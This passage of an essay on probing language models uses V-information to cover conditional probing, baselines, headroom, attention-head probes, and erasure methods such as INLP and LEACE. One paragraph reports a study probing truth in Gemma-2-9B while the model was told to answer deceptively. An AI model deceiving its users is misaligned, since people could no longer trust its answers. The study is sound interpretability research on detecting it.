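On part of speech, almost all of the decline comes from information that the embedding already supplied. Adding the embedding lowers the loss by 0.008 bits at layer 4 and by 0.045 bits at layer 12. The deeper layers keep the information the network computed from context, but the word itself becomes harder to recover with a linear probe. The gap between layers 3 and 9 also shrinks from 0.013 bits to 0.001 when the embedding is added, with V-entropies of 0.110 and 0.109 bits.

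Among the other properties, conditioning removes a quarter of the decline for dependency labels and very little for entities and sentiment. Sentiment is harder to extract with a linear probe from RoBERTa's last layers than from earlier ones, even when the probe also has the original words.

### Using the theory to find errors

Because I_V(B→Y|R) cannot be negative, a conditional score below the baselined one must come from estimation error. For example, ELMo's first layer has 0.17 bits of conditional information about sentiment and 0.18 bits of baselined information. In RoBERTa, adding the embedding to layer 4 raises the loss on sentiment from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, and adding it to layer 8 raises the loss on entities from 0.168 to 0.171 bits. The best wide probe could have ignored the embedding and done no worse, so either training did not find that probe, perhaps because the extra weights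 led it to overfit, or the narrower probe happened to do better on the held-out sample.

These are the only two rises among RoBERTa's 60 combinations of layer and property, so the errors look small. However, this check misses any error that does not push the gap below zero. An error of 0.004 bits is small compared with the 0.044-bit fall in baselined part-of-speech information, but it is more than half of the 0.007-bit fall in conditional information. Conditional part-of-speech information stays between 0.224 and 0.227 bits from layer 3 to layer 11, and the slight dip at layer 12 may or may not be real.

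### What counts as adding information

A layer can add information to the baseline and still have a conditional score of zero. In the example of "plan" and "walk", suppose R is a single flag that is 1 when the word has its unusual part of speech and 0 otherwise. If B is 1 for "plan" and 0 for "walk", and Y is 1 for noun and 0 for verb, then Y = B XOR R. The word and the flag together determine the part of speech, and by Shannon's measure the flag adds 0.47 bits. A linear probe on [B; R] gains none of them, because the flag should push "plan" towards verb and "walk" towards noun, but the probe can only shift its score in the same direction for both. An MLP would gain the full 0.47 bits.

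A score can also be positive when R adds no new information in Shannon's sense. In the earlier example where Y is a XOR b, let B be the two coin flips and R their product, ab. R is a function of B, so I(R;Y|B) is zero, but with linear probes R adds 1 bit of conditional V-information because it supplies the product, which a linear probe cannot compute from a and b.

RoBERTa's scores reflect both the information in the surrounding words, which a single word's embedding lacks, and the network's computation on those words. To separate the two, a researcher could add the neighbouring words' embeddings to the baseline, which the definition for several inputs allows.

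### Measurements on current models

ELMo dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019. No one appears to have published the same measurement (each layer's conditional V-information beyond the word embeddings) for a current large language model.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 54,000 linear-probe evaluations on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Probes were most accurate on layers 50% to 70% of the way through the network. The study compared plain accuracies rather than gains over a baseline, so the decline in later layers could be a loss of accessible word identity, as with part of speech in RoBERTa, or a loss of information built from context.

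In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for a word's last letter on the embedding and on later layers of 16 models. After they subtracted what simple features of the word predict, the embedding already held 73% of the linearly readable signal they found at the word's own position. Because the probes were separate, the remaining 27% is a baselined figure, and the conditional contribution could be larger.

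Garg ran a conditional comparison with a different baseline on Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The baseline recorded who placed each disc but not whether later moves flipped its colour. Adding the network's vectors to this baseline raised a linear probe's accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9% when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and empty, but left it almost unchanged when they were black, white and empty (76.8% without the vectors, 76.7% with them). This is probably the XOR problem in a real network, since a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two.

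Garg's other objection concerns comparisons between datasets. In a small transformer that estimates an average effect from several simulated studies, the conditional gain in R² for one internal quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the studies became noisier. The largest gain available from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the network still captured about 95% of the available gain. Conditional scores from different datasets should therefore be reported with the largest gain available in each. The comparison of RoBERTa's layers doesn't have this problem because every layer was tested on the same text.

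*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states help predict a model's mistakes beyond what its output already reveals. Hidden states alone reach an AUROC of 0.683 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a baseline of output probabilities and question features reaches 0.681. The baselined difference between them is only 0.002, but adding the hidden states to the baseline raises its AUROC by about 0.05. The evidence is not strong enough to confirm that gain.

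In the same experiment, a handful of baseline features received almost no weight when joined to 24,576 hidden dimensions, and the combined probe scored like a probe on the hidden states alone. When this happens, conditional probing reduces to baselined probing. The remedy was to compress the hidden states before adding the features. The problem is less likely with RoBERTa, because its embedding and layers have equal width.

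The measured gain also depends on the baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that hidden states can detect errors well by themselves and still add little to a strong set of output signals. Removing signals from the baseline can increase the apparent gain from hidden states while making the combined detector worse, so the gain is hard to interpret without the baseline's score.

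### Comparing two representations

The two conditional terms, I_V(R→Y|B) and I_V(B→Y|R), can also measure how similar two representations are. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, January 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a property if neither adds usable information to the other. RoBERTa's embedding and layer 12 are not functionally similar for part of speech, because layer 12 adds 0.219 bits to the embedding and the embedding adds 0.045 bits to layer 12.

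Almudévar and Ortega estimate each term by stitching. They take a classifier that works on representation 2, train a simple map from representation 1 into the space of representation 2, and run the classifier on the mapped vectors. Any increase in loss over the classifier's original loss is the V-information that representation 2 adds to representation 1. The probe family contains only that classifier, with or without a map applied before it.

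This family is narrower than the one in conditional probing because each member uses only one of the two representations. The estimate is a baselined score with negative values set to zero. In the original "plan" and "walk" example, it would give R 0 bits beyond the word, while conditional probing gives 0.47. Stitching is suited to testing whether one representation can replace another, but it can miss information that is usable only when the two are combined.

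To compare whole representations, Almudévar and Ortega predict one vector from the other with a fixed-variance Gaussian family, which turns the score into R². They tested 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other, so they use the lower of the two scores as the similarity. The probe family also mattered: layers that looked different when the map could only be a rotation looked more alike when it could be any linear function plus a constant. Layers that could reconstruct each other almost perfectly nearly always supported the same classifications, but many pairs that supported the same classifications could not reconstruct each other. None of the models was a transformer, and they leave open whether the results carry over to language.

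## What a result shows about the model

Layer 4 of RoBERTa adds 0.226 bits of usable information about parts of speech to what the word embedding provides. A probe on the embedding alone has a loss of 0.335 bits, and loss can't fall below zero, so the gain is at least two-thirds of the largest possible. This comparison helps in judging the size of the gain, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information.

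### Is the figure large?

Garg turns this comparison into a general method for scores measured as R². The researcher first names a simple part of the input, O, such as the spelling of a place name. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the highest it could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's result becomes a share of it:

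share of headroom = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The top line is a score measured relative to a baseline, so it can be negative. Garg also gives a conditional version, which with ideal predictors is at least as large as this score and never exceeds 1. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing has a lower bound but is not capped at 1.

The ceiling matters most when the data change, as they did when the simulated studies became noisier. The probe's target was the studies' total precision, which depends on their sampling variances and on how much the true effect varies between studies. Garg used the sampling variances as the floor, while the variation in the true effect was hidden. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, which Garg could calculate exactly, fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom therefore barely changed,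 from 78% to 82%.

Headroom shrinks when the floor rises or the ceiling falls. The floor rises if the target no longer depends on the hidden quantity, and the ceiling falls if the hidden quantity can no longer be inferred from the input. Here, the lower ceiling caused most of the decrease.

Floors also differ between datasets. Probes on scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, reached an R² of 0.81 on one real dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the shares of headroom were close, at 57% and 52%.

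Garg then calculated floors for four well-known studies of what language models represent. For the text models, the floor came from classifiers that saw only short sequences of letters or words from the input. For Othello-GPT, it was based on which player had placed each disc, ignoring later flips.

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of New York City places (Llama-2) | R² | 0.33 | 0.22 (7B model), 0.36 (70B model) |
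| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education and status (Llama-2-Chat) | Accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The truth probe gives the strongest evidence that the model represents the property being probed, because wording cues learned from number comparisons don't help with translations. The same kind of probe tested on number comparisons would show little about the model, since wording alone gives 0.97 to 0.99 there. The user probes barely exceed their floor. The conversations were role-played to reveal the user attributes, so this result neither establishes nor rules out that the model represents them.

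Probes on Llama-2 recover more of the headroom for world locations than for New York locations. The letters in a place name alone give an R² of 0.61 for world locations, but the probes still recover 63% to 77% of the headroom across the world and US datasets. On the Othello board, a non-linear probe recovers 45% of the headroom, while the linear probe falls below the floor. This fits the earlier explanation that reading a disc's colour requires an XOR.

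These shares come out too high if either reference point, the floor or the ceiling, is set too low. Nobody knows the ceiling for the text models, so Garg set it to 1, which can only make the shares too low.

### Could the model use the information?

A probe may extract information in a way that no part of the network can. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the representation. The network's design then determines the probe family. Many models end in a linear map followed by a softmax, so for the last layer the principle gives the usual linear probe.

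For earlier layers they looked at attention heads, the components through which a transformer moves information between words. A head works in three steps.

1. It multiplies each word's vector by two learned matrices, which produce a "key" and a "query" for that word.
2. It scores each pair of words by the dot product of one word's key and the other's query.
3. It converts the scores into weights with a softmax.

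The probe does the same with new matrices, which the researchers train to predict a sentence's syntax tree. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the tree that linguists assigned. V is therefore the set of all tree predictions a single head could make, and the result is V-information in bits per sentence.

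| Model | Best layer | V-information | Share of the estimated 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |

Pimentel and colleagues used a deep network to estimate the 31.2 bits of mutual information between an English sentence and its tree, so the percentages are approximate. An untrained network with BERT's architecture did not show this pattern, which means training made the trees accessible to an attention head.

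They also tried a probe that uses one matrix for both keys and queries, as a stand-in for earlier syntax probes. Its scores are symmetric, so "dog" paired with "barks" gets the same score as "barks" paired with "dog", although only one of the words depends on the other. The best symmetric probe recovered about 23 bits. A researcher who used only symmetric probes would have underestimated by about 5 bits what an attention head in BERT could extract.

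However, the probe is trained to find the best matrices, while a trained head's matrices are fixed. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights from BERT's own heads into the same tree formula, none of the results closely resembled syntax trees. The 28.0 bits are an upper limit on what one head could use at that layer. Several heads might each use part of the information, or the model might use little of it.

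### Does the model use it?

Hewitt thinks a probing result is worth having even if the model doesn't use the information. He argues that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict", and illustrates this with prime numbers. A computer can quickly write out the digits of a large prime of the form 2ᵏ − 1. "The next prime after 2ᵏ − 1" also specifies exactly one number, but no known method finds its digits quickly. Hewitt feels that he knows the first prime but not the second, because the second still takes so much work to find.

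Hewitt's practical argument is that people adapt a trained network to many tasks and may never use its original predictions. Information that the network does not use in one task may matter after further training, or when another system reads a middle layer. On this view, each successful probe proves a lower limit on what the network can be said to know. A better probe raises the limit, which seems to make knowledge depend on the investigator. Hewitt is willing to accept that, but adds that the better method existed before anyone found it, so the information was already extractable.

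This is a good argument for measuring the information a network makes available, but it doesn't support the claim that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words. Many readers will take a high score to mean that BERT does.

In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman distinguishes carrying information from exploiting it. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver exploits only what it shows about the streets. Yetman counts an internal state as a representation of a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Probes can test the first two conditions, but testing the last two requires intervening on the state.

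Yetman defines carrying information as having mutual information above zero. If almost every layer preserves the whole input, almost every layer meets that condition for any property of the text, so the second condition has to distinguish between layers. Yetman argues that a small linear probe is enough to test the second condition, because the larger network could learn anything such a probe can. A successful probe therefore shows what the later layers could have learned, which may differ from what they did learn.

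#### Erasing a property

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes a property from a layer and measures how much worse the model then performs. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers can no longer predict the property. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. They found that a property's probing score need not match its importance for the model's task.

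In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment on BERT with two more precise methods. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction from the average vector of all other classes to the average vector of that class. LEACE makes the smallest change that removes all linear information about the class labels.

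The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words when none are masked, which is 94.1% before any deletion. Each cell lists the accuracy after deleting the property, then the accuracy after deleting random directions.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech (fine) | Part of speech (coarse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original 2021 figures | 7.1% / 12.3% | 12.3% / 56.5% | 61.9% / 89.7% |
| INLP, 2025 repeat | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
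| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In the repeat, INLP made 765 projections to remove the fine tags, and BERT-base's vectors have only 768 entries. Deleting that many random directions hurt performance more than deleting the tags did, so the drop to 14.6% is no evidence about whether the model uses parts of speech. LEACE deleted 45 directions, and deleting 45 random ones made almost no difference, so its drop to 71.0% is much better evidence that the model depends on what LEACE removed.

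It is harder to tell whether that was only the part of speech. The same vector also identifies the word, and moving nouns and verbs to a common average may make some words harder to distinguish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that erasure can leave some of the property behind or affect other concepts. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues checked for damage to other information by adding the correct labels back. Accuracy then rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% with LEACE, but to only 87.1% for dependency labels with INLP. In 2023, the philosopher Harding proposed a more direct check, which is to erase one property and test whether probes for other properties still give the same predictions.

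#### Deleting one direction is not enough

Many studies delete only the direction that a probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a vector that stores the same label twice, h = (y, y), to show why this fails. If a probe reads only the first entry, deleting that entry makes that probe fail, but a new probe can read the label from the second. Performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first entry and doesn't change if it reads the second. The vector still contains the label in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs it.

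Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On that task, deleting the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe still scored 100%. Jiang then used INLP to delete directions until no linear probe beat chance. In two pretrained models, this lowered accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while random deletions of the same size lowered it by less than 3%.

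In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, the layer where a probe read the property best differed from the layer where deletion did the most damage. A ranking of layers by V-information therefore does not establish how much the model relies on each layer.

Other interventions work on smaller units. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a vector into many features, few of which are active at once. They ranked these features twice, first by their weight in the probe and then by their effect on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Deleting features on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe list and 1%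 for random features.

The changed answers did not become more truthful. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a clearer difference between probe and model in Llama-3.2-1B, where deleting features used only by the probe changed none of the model's top predictions.

A probe can read a property accurately from features that the model mostly ignores. This is a problem for someone who hopes to change the model's behaviour by editing what the probe found, but not for someone who only wants to read the property. It is also unsafe to conclude that a model wasn't using something because deleting it changes nothing. Yetman points out that a model may have two sufficient causes for the same behaviour, so the behaviour may persist when one is deleted.

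### Does a low figure mean absence?

V-information depends on the best probe in a family, so a low score from one probe does not show that V-information is low. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) deleted the directions that best distinguished languages from the models' vectors. In three models, probes trained before the deletion then identified the language only 24% to 36% of the time, but linear probes trained on the altered vectors still scored above 99.7%.

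Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, used V-information to define successful erasure. A function h guards a representation R against a property Z if

I_V(h(R)→Z) < ε

for some small threshold ε. The definition names a probe family, so it leaves open what other families can extract.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that V-information for linear probes is zero exactly when every class has the same average vector. Equal averages imply zero V-information because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average vector. If all classes share that average, the probe can do no better than making the same prediction for every input.

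LEACE makes the averages equal with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average vector. W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, P picks out the directions that vary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This map changes the vectors less on average than any other linear map with a constant that makes the averages equal.

The guarantee applies only to loss, so a probe's accuracy can still exceed that of a constant guess. In the 2025 BERT experiment, a probe trained after LEACE correctly predicted 16.3% of fine-grained part-of-speech tags, compared with 13.2% for always guessing the most common tag.

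The earlier XOR example shows how much information can remain. For two coin flips, a and b, the matching cases (0,0) and (1,1) average to (½, ½), and so do the differing cases (0,1) and (1,0). The pair is therefore already perfectly guarded against linear probes for a XOR b, so LEACE would leave it unchanged, even though the pair and a XOR b share a full bit of mutual information.

A later step in the network can make that bit available again. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no classifier trained on guarded vectors cannot reveal a yes-or-no property, under a simplified model in which classifiers output only two probability values. This protection fails with more classes. A linear classifier with four classes can identify which of the four coin-flip cases occurred, and a linear probe can then recover a XOR b exactly from its output. Belrose and colleagues address a similar problem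 in deep networks by applying LEACE at every layer. This removes the information a linear probe could use at each layer, but a non-linear step between layers could still use what remains.

Xu and colleagues found such leaks when they tested methods for making automated decisions fair. These methods train a network to produce features that a second classifier, the adversary, cannot use to predict a sensitive attribute such as gender or age. In effect, they minimise V-information about the attribute for the adversary's family of classifiers.

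Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one of three families of classifiers, then tried to predict the attribute from each set of features with all three. One family predicts by a weighted vote of the training examples, and the other two are MLPs with two and three layers. The three datasets were standard ones on income, credit and health. The features usually hid the attribute best from the family they had been trained against. In one case, features trained against the voting classifier looked evenly mixed when plotted, but a two-layer MLP still predicted the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857.
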